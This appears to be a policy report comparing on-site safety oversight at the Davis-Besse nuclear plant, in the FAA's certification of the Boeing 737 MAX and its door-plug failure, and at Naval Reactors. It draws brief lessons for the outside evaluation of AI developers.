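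Accounts differ on how long the corrosion took. The task force thought it had probably gone on for several years. In 2007 the resident inspectors told the NRC about an analysis they had discovered, in which a consultancy working for FirstEnergy concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If so, there might have been no large hole to find in 2000. But FirstEnergy had commissioned the analysis for an arbitration with its insurer, where rapid corrosion would presumably have helped its case. The rust in the filters from 1999 also fits the longer period better.

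### What the residents knew and did not follow up

The senior resident inspector in April 2000 told the NRC's task force that he had known about boric acid on the head when the outage began, but did not look into it or tell his supervisor. He remembered white crystals, though not a large amount, and was unsure which of the plant's reports he had read. One report included photographs of thick red-brown deposits, while another mentioned only an accumulation of boron. GAO later printed a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head and said the resident inspector had been shown it.

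He also trusted the plant to deal with the problem. In 1998 boric acid had corroded three of the eight nuts on a valve, and he alone had carried out the NRC's special inspection of that incident. After the inspection he thought well of the plant's programme against acid corrosion and its plans to improve it. The NRC cited FirstEnergy for violations but never went back to check what the company had done. Some of the people who handled the acid in 2000 had missed the training that FirstEnergy had promised.

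The task force concluded that the residents were in "a unique position" to work out that a nozzle was leaking. By the April 2000 outage they knew most or all of what they needed. Coolant had been leaking for years from a source nobody could find, some carbon steel part was rusting, and there had been acid on the head at three refuellings in a row. FirstEnergy attributed the acid to leaking flanges above the head, although it had found few or no leaks there in 1996, 1998 and 1999. Each of these facts had a harmless explanation on its own.

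The residents passed on much of what they knew. Their supervisor in the regional office noted the coolers and filters repeatedly in his daily log over about three years, and he said he normally raised such matters at the region's morning meeting. Senior managers remembered little of this, and none of them told the residents to investigate. The supervisor had asked FirstEnergy about the leakage and accepted its explanations as plausible.

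Understaffing contributed. From November 1998 to October 1999, when the problems with the filters and coolers were at their worst, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, against an average of 2,558 at single-reactor sites in the region. A supporting engineer's post in the regional office was vacant for long periods, and for a time the supervisor also had to oversee another plant that had shut down over safety problems. But the site had both residents again by the April 2000 outage, when the most important lapse occurred, so a shortage of residents cannot fully explain it.

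The plant's reputation probably did more damage. Nearly everyone the task force interviewed in the region considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the region sent its people to plants that seemed to need them more. From July 1999 to February 2002, no senior manager from the division that supervised the residents visited the site. With fewer inspections, the region was also less likely to discover that the plant's good rating was wrong.

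The inspection procedures gave residents little help. The NRC had an optional procedure for checking how plants controlled boric acid corrosion, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in September 2001 because of low use. None of the inspectors whom the task force interviewed had received training in this kind of corrosion. The Reactor Oversight Process began during the April 2000 outage, and residents spent some of their time learning the new system. The coolant leakage reached in 1999 would have turned the system's leakage indicator white and led to an extra inspection, but the leakage had dropped back into the green range by the time the system was in use.

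Several inspectors who visited from elsewhere, and had not grown used to the plant, also missed the problem. A specialist examined welds on the head in April 2000, the same week that the plant filmed the deposits, and did not recall seeing anything unusual. In February 2001 a team reviewed how the plant identified and corrected its own faults. The team chose what to examine from a list of one-line summaries, and did not select the one that mentioned boric acid leaking from the head. No one in the region had suggested that the team look at the leakage.

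Davis-Besse shows that daily presence and full access are not enough. It is weaker evidence that residents are ineffective, partly because the same office had caught a smaller leak. In December 1998, FirstEnergy planned to fix a leaking valve without removing the insulation around it, until an NRC inspector asked about corrosion underneath. Workers then removed the insulation and found a second leak that extended around three-quarters of the joint. In the summary of its inspection report, the NRC praised the plant's response but did not mention that the inspector had prompted it. The agency used these summaries to assess the plant, so FirstEnergy got credit in the record for the residents' success.

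### The shutdown order the NRC did not issue

The discovery in 2002 came from an inspection that the NRC had demanded because of cracks at other plants. In early 2001, operators at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. A crack along a nozzle's length usually just leaks, but one that goes all the way around can let the pressure shoot the nozzle out of the head. In August 2001 the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Someone comparing plants could see a danger that was easy to miss at any one of them, but an evaluator who works inside a single AI developer would not be able to make that kind of comparison.

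FirstEnergy wanted to delay the inspection until its scheduled refuelling on 30 March 2002. By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 high-risk plants that had not settled on an earlier date. Cracks had been found in all six other operating reactors by the same manufacturer. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year and sent it to the Commission on 21 November. The director of the office that regulates reactors wrote in the covering memo that without the inspections, "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured".

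*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), by the NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, describes what happened next. On about 27 November, a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's nuclear president, told him about the order and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, keep its backup systems available and give staff extra training. It said it could not refuel any earlier because the new fuel would not have arrived.

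On 28 November, 12 to 16 NRC staff met to discuss the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order rather than accept the offer. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to shoot out, or some other serious event to occur, before 16 February, and the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's date. Nobody could later produce notes of the meeting or a list of who attended. The agency did not send FirstEnergy a written rationale until a year later.

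The Inspector General found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy money had driven the delay "in large part", and that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The commissioners rejected this in a January 2003 letter, calling most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC argued that the bulletin had always allowed a later date if a plant could justify it, and that the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy could not. It also pointed out that the staff's predictions about the nozzles had been correct. Five of the 69 had cracks, but only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it did not go through the wall. The commissioners thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about, but accepted that the staff should have documented the decision sooner.

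The commissioners were right about the nozzles. The end-of-year deadline had no technical basis, so missing it by 47 days was not obviously reckless. Even at the fastest rate in the tests, the acid could have removed only about half an inch more steel in that time. How the staff reached the decision is harder to defend. The draft order depended on whether FirstEnergy had shown that the plant was safe, whereas the second vote depended on whether an accident was likely within 11 weeks. A regulator who asks the second question will almost always let work continue, because serious accidents are unlikely in any period that short.

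The staff also had misleading information. FirstEnergy had shown them still pictures of nozzles that were mostly clear of deposits, but not the videos of the rest of the head. In its presentations, the company admitted that some boric acid remained but did not say how much or that it was rust-coloured. The task force thought the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner with accurate information. Anyone who had looked closely at the head in April 2000 could have corrected FirstEnergy's account, so the resident's decision not to follow up mattered more than it seemed to at the time.

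### Where the inquiries differ

The task force, which had a broad remit, concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed FirstEnergy, the wider industry and the NRC. It mainly criticised the agency for failing to put together information it already had. Its criticism of the decision on the shutdown date was mostly about the lack of documentation. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, attacked the task force's treatment of the abandoned order. The Inspector General's first inquiry was narrower, covering only the decision on the date and not the causes of the corrosion.

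In October of that year, the NRC (2003) released a second inquiry by the Inspector General, which covered the agency's oversight during the April 2000 outage. The staff contested little of it. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed that the NRC needed to better identify such problems and wrote that the issues resembled some of those the task force had raised. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the Inspector General, Bell (2004), noted that the staff had acknowledged "an institutional failure" in their reply.

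GAO covered both the missed corrosion and the delayed shutdown, and was harsher about the delay than the task force had been. It wrote in its draft report that the NRC's own estimate of the risk of waiting exceeded the levels the agency generally accepts. The NRC (2004) replied that this was "not factually correct". In general, the NRC was much more willing to admit that its inspectors had missed something than that its managers had made a bad decision.

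### Penalties and reforms

On 13 March 2002 the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter under which the plant needed the agency's approval to restart (NRC 2002). The reactor stayed shut until March 2004. By late 2002 FirstEnergy expected to spend $115 million on the recovery work and a new head, up from an earlier estimate of $50 million to $70 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The NRC issued its red finding in 2003. The following year it estimated that the plant had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the 12 months before the shutdown, counting other equipment faults found during the repairs. That is 60 times the threshold for a red finding. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever. It proposed $5 million of this for running the reactor while coolant leaked through the head, and only a small part of the rest for giving the NRC inaccurate information.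 In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees, who received probation, and acquitted a contractor.

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Several concerned the residents. The task force wanted the NRC to train inspectors in boric acid corrosion, set minimum staffing levels for resident posts, and periodically inspect plants' corrosion programmes. It also wanted inspectors to keep following problems that had not yet become formal findings. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants of this type to inspect their reactor heads regularly, using methods that could detect damage before a leak became visible.

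The 2026 overhaul moves away from some of this. It sets a three-year interval between inspections of how a plant corrects its own faults, which is longer than the gap of two and a half years that the task force criticised at Davis-Besse. The new test of actual impact might also have kept the boric acid out of the public reports, because the senior resident knew of no impact from it in April 2000.

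## Accident inquiries: the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the door plug failure

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Most of the people who had the facts worked for Boeing, and several of them were ODA unit members, whereas at Davis-Besse government inspectors had most of the facts and did not follow them up. After the crashes, several official inquiries examined how the FAA had come to certify the aircraft, and they disagreed about how much delegation was to blame.

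### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward. AVweb's *Review Panel* explains that this tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

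Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever make. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. Because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed, the new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the rate as 0.27 degrees a second, so the full movement took about nine seconds.

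The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS took its reading from only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down even though the aircraft was flying normally. Pilots could interrupt it with the switches on their control wheels, but it started again five seconds later if the false reading continued. To stop it for good, they had to cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and few of them knew that MCAS existed.

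The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two flights of the same Lion Air MAX. On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to the aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, which led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the switches. The next morning, a different crew took off in the aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

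The FAA responded with an emergency directive on what pilots should do if the stabiliser moved on its own. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

The FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as separate safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft. Correcting any one of them before 2018 would probably have made a sensor failure much easier to survive.

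### How Boeing assessed the danger

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an MCAS malfunction and assumed, consistent with FAA guidance, that they would react to a runaway stabiliser within four seconds. But in November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

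The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, also questioned Boeing's arithmetic. Boeing had classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the chance of it had to be no more than about 1 in 10 million per flight hour. In working this out, Boeing took credit for the aircraft being in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres only a thousandth of the time. That left a much easier target for the system itself, which could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours:

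0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The JATR team thought the one-in-a-thousand figure, which came from FAA guidance, was meant for choosing flight tests and not for this kind of calculation. The figure also fits the accidents poorly, because neither crew was doing anything unusual when MCAS activated. Both aircraft were climbing away from the airport.

Boeing then changed MCAS without redoing the analysis. Its engineers had examined possible failures using revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E, but the JATR team found no documented safety analysis after revision C. The engineers had decided that high speed was the critical case, and that several false activations were no worse than one because the pilots would correct each in turn. An evaluator who tests an AI model but isn't told about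 a later round of training could be misled in much the same way.

### What the FAA delegated

The FAA initially delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans to Boeing's ODA. Even this was unusual, since the JATR team did not find that the FAA commonly let other companies accept their own plans. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the plans, including those that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers but later delegated them too.

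The Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* gives an even higher figure, from an agency official who said that Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work by 2018. That estimate covers Boeing's work in general, so it does not show that the share rose further on the MAX.

The FAA thought it was reasonable to delegate the MCAS documents because it believed MCAS was a small change. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify the significant features of an updated aircraft, and that Boeing had not listed MCAS among them. The omission was partly deliberate. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser on older 737s. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a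 greater certification and training impact". A unit member agreed with the plan.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator before flying the new one. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on sales to Southwest alone.

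On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

### What reached the FAA's engineers

Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). But FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew about the changes, and Boeing mentioned them in briefings to other FAA staff while playing down their importance. According to Courthouse News, the FAA's certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020) that they had been unaware of the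 changes. So part of the failure was inside the FAA, where people who knew about the changes did not tell the colleagues who needed to know.

The paperwork would not have helped those colleagues much. Boeing had mostly revised documents from the previous 737, and its description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. The JATR team concluded that an FAA engineer could not have learned from the documents which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. The hazard analysis was a summary that left out the underlying assumptions, and it arrived when the aircraft was almost ready for the FAA's official flight tests, too late to affect the design.

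The FAA also had few people who could have asked the right questions. Its Boeing office had 24 engineers, or two for each Boeing aircraft programme. The Bulletin reported that two engineers with 50 years' experience between them left the office midway through the MAX project, frustrated by the amount of paperwork. One replacement had little experience of flight controls, and the other was a new hire who had finished a master's degree three years earlier.

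### What Boeing's unit members knew

The House committee traced several occasions on which unit members knew about problems with the MAX.

| Date | What unit members knew or did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 onwards | At least four learned that a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to react to MCAS | The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | One agreed to present MCAS as part of an older system | The committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA |
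| December 2015 | One asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | One raised concerns after a test flight about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Boeing colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them, and the unit member did not tell the FAA |
| 2017 | One agreed to wait until 2020 to repair an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed | Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert by the time of the Lion Air crash |

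These episodes support the argument that delegation draws on expertise, since unit members identified two of the main causes of the crashes more than two years before the first crash. They discussed these problems with other Boeing employees but took no further action.

Boeing's procedures encouraged this. According to the JATR, unit members had to try to resolve difficulties inside the ODA before involving the FAA. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters and only to clarify an FAA method of showing compliance, and the unit member then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation. A vague worry about MCAS would have been hard to fit into that category.

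The unit members may also have found their colleagues' answers convincing, since Boeing's test pilots were experts and thought an airline crew could cope. The committee had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to search and knew by then which emails mattered. It also acknowledged that not all of these episodes broke FAA rules, which suggests that the rules required too little of unit members.

The FAA had good reason to worry about Boeing's ODA before certifying the MAX. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations against Boeing for an initial payment of $12 million. Some had found Boeing employees promoting the company's interests when they were supposed to represent the FAA's. The settlement stated that the ODA's two most senior people "will not advocate" for Boeing. The House committee considered the penalty insignificant compared with Boeing's profits. DeFazio and Larsen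 (2022), the congressmen who had led the committee's investigation, later complained to the inspector general that the FAA was still reluctant to consider penalties over the MAX.

### When FAA managers sided with Boeing

Government engineers did object to other parts of Boeing's aircraft, unrelated to MCAS, and their own managers sometimes overruled them. FAA specialists wanted Boeing to redesign the MAX's rudder cables for safety reasons, but Boeing resisted and FAA managers took its side. The managers also sided with Boeing in a dispute over protecting the 787 from lightning.

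The FAA also granted Boeing an exception that let it build the MAX without a central display showing pilots what has failed and which warning to deal with first. Airliners newly certified since 1982 have commonly had one, but Boeing argued that adding it to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. Both accident crews faced several warnings at once, and the House committee thought the display might have reduced their confusion.

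The committee attributed the FAA's behaviour to "regulatory capture". The term fits these decisions better than it fits the handling of MCAS, because here FAA specialists had identified a problem or a departure from the rules, and government employees chose to accept it.

The FAA was also slow after the Lion Air crash. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. Its staff concluded that an independent reader of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked. Gates reported that FAA managers were still reviewing this conclusion when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed, and that they never finalised it because events had made it moot.

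### Where the inquiries disagree

The four main inquiries had different tasks. The Special Committee was the most favourable to the existing system. The DOT Office of Inspector General's final audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), was considerably more critical.

| Inquiry | How it worked | Conclusion on delegation |
|---|---|---|
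| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Technical specialists reviewed the flight control system for about five months | Extensive delegation can be safe with enough FAA involvement, which MCAS did not get |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | Aviation experts held discussions for six months, with instructions not to find fault | The certification system is effective and delegation should continue |
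| House committee, September 2020 | Democratic staff investigated for 18 months, with company emails and formal interviews | Excessive delegation weakened the FAA and created conflicts of interest |
| DOT Office of Inspector General, February 2021 | Government auditors examined the FAA's procedures and its oversight of Boeing | The ODA's structure does not ensure that unit members are independent enough |

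The Special Committee based its confidence partly on a safety statistic that evidently leaves out both MAX crashes, presumably because they involved foreign airlines. It reported that deaths on air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019, a period when the FAA was delegating much of its work. Both crashes fell within the 2019 financial year, and their 346 deaths would have added about 35 per 100 million, given the committee's figure of about 1 billion US passengers a year. The statistic therefore can't be used to judge how well the system handled the MAX.

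The inquiries also disagreed about whether the FAA should have treated the MAX as a new aircraft. The FAA certified it as an amended version of a design from 1967, so engineers reviewed only the changes and the parts those changes affected. The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts, many of whom worked for the FAA, Boeing or the wider industry, and they consistently said that certifying the MAX as new would not have produced a safer aircraft. The House committee thought a full review might have revealed how MCAS interacted with the rest of the aircraft.

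The JATR gave a more useful answer. It found that the FAA had followed its rule on amended designs, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes. The Special Committee also wanted the FAA to consider such effects more. The inspector general likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The federal oversight website lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on amended designs.

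### How much was due to delegation

Delegation mattered most after Boeing redesigned MCAS. If the FAA had not delegated the safety documents, one of its engineers would have had to approve them and might have asked what had changed. The JATR team believed that FAA involvement "would likely have resulted in design changes" that improved safety. Delegation also left the most worrying information with people whose employer had a financial interest in keeping attention off MCAS.

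However, direct FAA review would have had several of the same weaknesses. An FAA engineer would have depended on the same incomplete documents and compared Boeing's four-second assumption with FAA guidance that supported it. Asking Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, might not have helped either. He approved the redesign in 2016 and later told the House committee that he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken over ten seconds to react.

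The FAA did more of the work itself when it recertified the MAX. According to HSToday, it kept the compliance findings on the design changes instead of delegating them to Boeing. Recertification took until November 2020, 20 months after the grounding. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each event. The FAA also had two accident investigations to draw on and the world's attention, so ordinary direct review would probably be less thorough. Even so, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

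Delegation was therefore probably a serious contributing cause, but it would have done less harm if Boeing had described MCAS honestly and the FAA's own staff had shared what they knew. The 2020 Act's rules on disclosure and on unit members' contact with the FAA address some of these problems, but they can do less to stop managers from overruling specialists whose objections they have heard.

### The door plug

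On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory.

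Workers at the factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets next to it. Boeing's procedures required them to record the removal, which would have prompted an inspection after reinstallation. Nobody made the record, and workers reinstalled the plug without its bolts. It stayed on the aircraft for about 150 flights, gradually moving upwards.

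In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight in removing parts. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because Boeing had repeatedly broken the same procedure and the FAA had not made sure the company corrected the problem.

The door plug failure was one of production rather than design, and it is hard to blame on designees. The FAA was still issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates itself, so a government inspector was responsible for the one on this aircraft. By then an interior panel hid the place where the bolts should have been, so using an inspector instead of a designee did not help the FAA catch a mistake that workers had made weeks earlier.

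The FAA had also known for years that Boeing was slow to correct production faults. The investigations it settled with Boeing in 2015 covered tools left inside aircraft and millions of misshapen fasteners, and in 2020 debris turned up in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered MAXs. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Renton, had warned the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality. He later testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

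The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Oversight of Boeing 737 and 787 Production* (2024) examined how the FAA identified and resolved production problems, and how it handled complaints of undue pressure in the factories. The auditors judged the FAA's processes for production problems ineffective. The audit stemmed from a letter the leaders of the House transportation committee sent in November 2021, more than two years before the door plug blew out.

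### More FAA inspectors in the factories

The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft after the accident and barred Boeing from making more than 38 MAXs a month. It also sent a team to check the production line, and Boeing failed 33 of the team's 89 product audits. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA administrator, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been "too hands off" and had focused on auditing paperwork at the expense of inspections.

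Whitaker put more FAA inspectors in the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the MAX's fuselage. They watch the work and talk to mechanics as well as reading records. This brought the FAA closer to the NRC's approach, because an inspector on the factory floor has some chance of seeing a worker open a door plug, and a mechanic worried about the schedule can tell someone outside the company. The inspectors supplemented Boeing's ODA, which continued to make design and production findings.

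There is little measured evidence on what the extra inspectors achieved. In October 2025, after FAA inspectors had reviewed Boeing's production lines, the agency let the company raise production to 42 aircraft a month. The FAA judged that Boeing had improved, but its decision does not show how much of the improvement was due to the inspectors, since Boeing had also slowed the line and changed its training.

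The trial in which Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks also cannot isolate the effect of the added inspectors, because they were in place throughout. Repeating the 89 audits of 2024 would show whether workers now follow Boeing's procedures more often. To find out whether the inspectors caused any improvement, the FAA would need to vary their numbers between comparable production lines and count the defects that reached finished aircraft.

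## Operating record: Naval Reactors and oversight in a secret programme

Naval Reactors is the usual example of on-site oversight working. This joint Navy and Energy Department office directs the design of American naval reactors, buys them and approves them. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded it in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. By its own account, the office has never had a reactor accident.

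### One director, two departments

President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, the programme's charter, in February 1982, the year Rickover retired. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires one person to head the programme in both the Navy and Energy departments, and that person must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The director's term is eight years, which a NASA (2003) study of the programme's lessons for human spaceflight called the longest in the military. The two secretaries need the president's approval to appoint a director, but they can shorten or extend the term if both agree.

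Congress gave the order the force of law in 1984. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), a section added in December 2025, keeps it in force "until changed by law", so a president can't replace it by signing another order. Another section, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, assigns the office's functions to the post the director holds in the Energy Department.

The programme also sets and enforces its own safety rules at its laboratories. GAO (1991) reviewed those laboratories and their prototypes, which are land-based reactors for testing designs and training crews. It noted that the programme was exempt from review by the NRC and by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's weapons sites. Environmental regulators did have access.

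### The field offices

According to *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), each of the programme's laboratories and training sites has a field office whose staff report directly to headquarters and check that contractors follow the programme's requirements. The shipyards have field offices too. In 2003 NASA counted about 240 people in these offices, with around 70 at each of the two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. Senior headquarters staff ran the offices and often returned to top jobs at headquarters, so their careers depended on headquarters and not on the contractor.

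GAO's review gives the best public description of their work. In the three years to December 1990, the laboratories' field offices carried out 919 formal audits of safety, health and environmental work. Representatives at Knolls also inspected activities daily and visited two of the prototypes each week to observe for three hours. Some visits were unannounced and could fall on any shift. Once a quarter, the representatives monitored the prototypes for 36 hours straight.

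Specialists from headquarters also visit. Spadafora, director of radiological controls at the Electric Boat shipyard, described a week in which a joint team from headquarters and the local office inspected work sites, watched work and interviewed employees (Spadafora, 2018). The NRC similarly combines resident and visiting inspectors.

When a Knolls representative recorded a deficiency, the responsible manager had a week to explain how to correct it. After a formal audit, the field office had to approve the contractor's plan for corrections and checked that the contractor carried it out. Naval Reactors can also stop work, because it makes the major technical decisions itself and is the contractor's customer. A representative who wants to halt a job needs to convince headquarters, which does not have to prove a legal case against the contractor. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC drafted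 a shutdown order and then negotiated the date with the plant's owner.

Rickover had his representatives write to him directly and often, and his successors kept the practice. In 2003 the field office heads, their technical assistants and the contractors' general managers each wrote to the director every two weeks. The field office heads also spoke to him privately at least as often. Captains of nuclear ships wrote monthly during maintenance and quarterly otherwise. The director could therefore compare a contractor's account of a problem with that of someone who had watched the work.

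These letters bypassed layers of managers but were not secret. Each author had to discuss the issue with the responsible engineers at headquarters, who could correct a misunderstanding. Letters like these might have helped at Davis-Besse, where the residents' supervisor logged the clogged filters for about three years and senior managers remembered little of it.

### Technical depth and responsibility from design to disposal

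Reporting directly to the top is useful only if both the person reporting and the person receiving the report understand reactors. Of about 380 headquarters staff in 2003, some 300 were engineers, and even the head of public communications had technical training. Three senior staff and then the director interviewed every engineer who applied. Those hired committed to five years and spent six months at a reactor engineering school. The director also interviewed every officer who applied to operate a reactor at sea, and made the final decision.

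The programme also demands a lot of its contractors' staff. GAO reported that a shift supervisor at a prototype needed a technical degree and at least five years of training. At the time, the NRC required shift supervisors at commercial plants to have a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

The programme is responsible for each reactor from the first research to the disposal of its radioactive parts. Its engineers may have to deal with the consequences of a decision for the rest of their careers, which gives them a reason to avoid short-term fixes. Important decisions also need the agreement of every technical manager whose area they affect, so the manager in charge of a ship's schedule cannot simply overrule the materials specialists.

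Naval Reactors has no large separate safety department, because it expects every engineer to treat safety as part of the job. NASA's team admired this but suggested, among other things, that NASA have stronger independent safety organisations. The programme tries to compensate for the lack of separation by encouraging dissent. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers are supposed to look for the opposing case themselves. By May 2003, more than 5,000 of the programme's people had attended a seminar on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger that focused on how organisations miss warnings from their own engineers.

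### The figures

*Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives the latest figures on ships and radiation. The programme, formally the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, gives the figures on reactors in a 2025 overview.

| Measure | Programme's figure |
|---|---|
| Reactors in operation, December 2024 | 97 |
| Operating experience, December 2024 | More than 7,600 reactor-years |
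| Nuclear-powered warships, end of 2025 | 69 submarines and 12 aircraft carriers |
| Reactor accidents | None |
| Total radiation exposure of shipyard and fleet personnel, 2025 | 340 rem, about 2% of the total in the peak year, 1966 |
| Average exposure per person, 2025 | 0.009 rem in shipyards, 0.006 rem in the fleet |
| Highest individual exposure, 1980–2025 | No one above 2 rem in a year; the federal limit is 5 |

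Naval Reactors is responsible for slightly more reactors than the 95 that the NRC rated for 2025. In 1967 the programme adopted a radiation dose limit of 5 rem a year, which became a binding federal limit 27 years later. Shipyard exposure rose by about a third in 2025, from 176 to 236 rem, which the programme attributes to having more ships in overhaul.

The exposure figures are probably the strongest part of the record. Radiation workers wear devices that measure their dose, which gives an auditor many thousands of readings a year to check, whereas an accident count of zero leaves little to examine. GAO checked the records of 153 workers at the laboratories and prototypes and found the system accurate. Exposure also fell while the fleet grew, so the drop can't be due to having fewer ships.

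The record on ordinary workplace injuries is less impressive than the programme's summary suggests. In 2025 its laboratories and training sites had 0.73 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. The summary compares this with 2.6 for American industry in general the year before. But the Energy Department, whose laboratories do more comparable work, had 0.72. The programme's rate of injuries that kept people off work was 0.29, compared with the department's 0.16.

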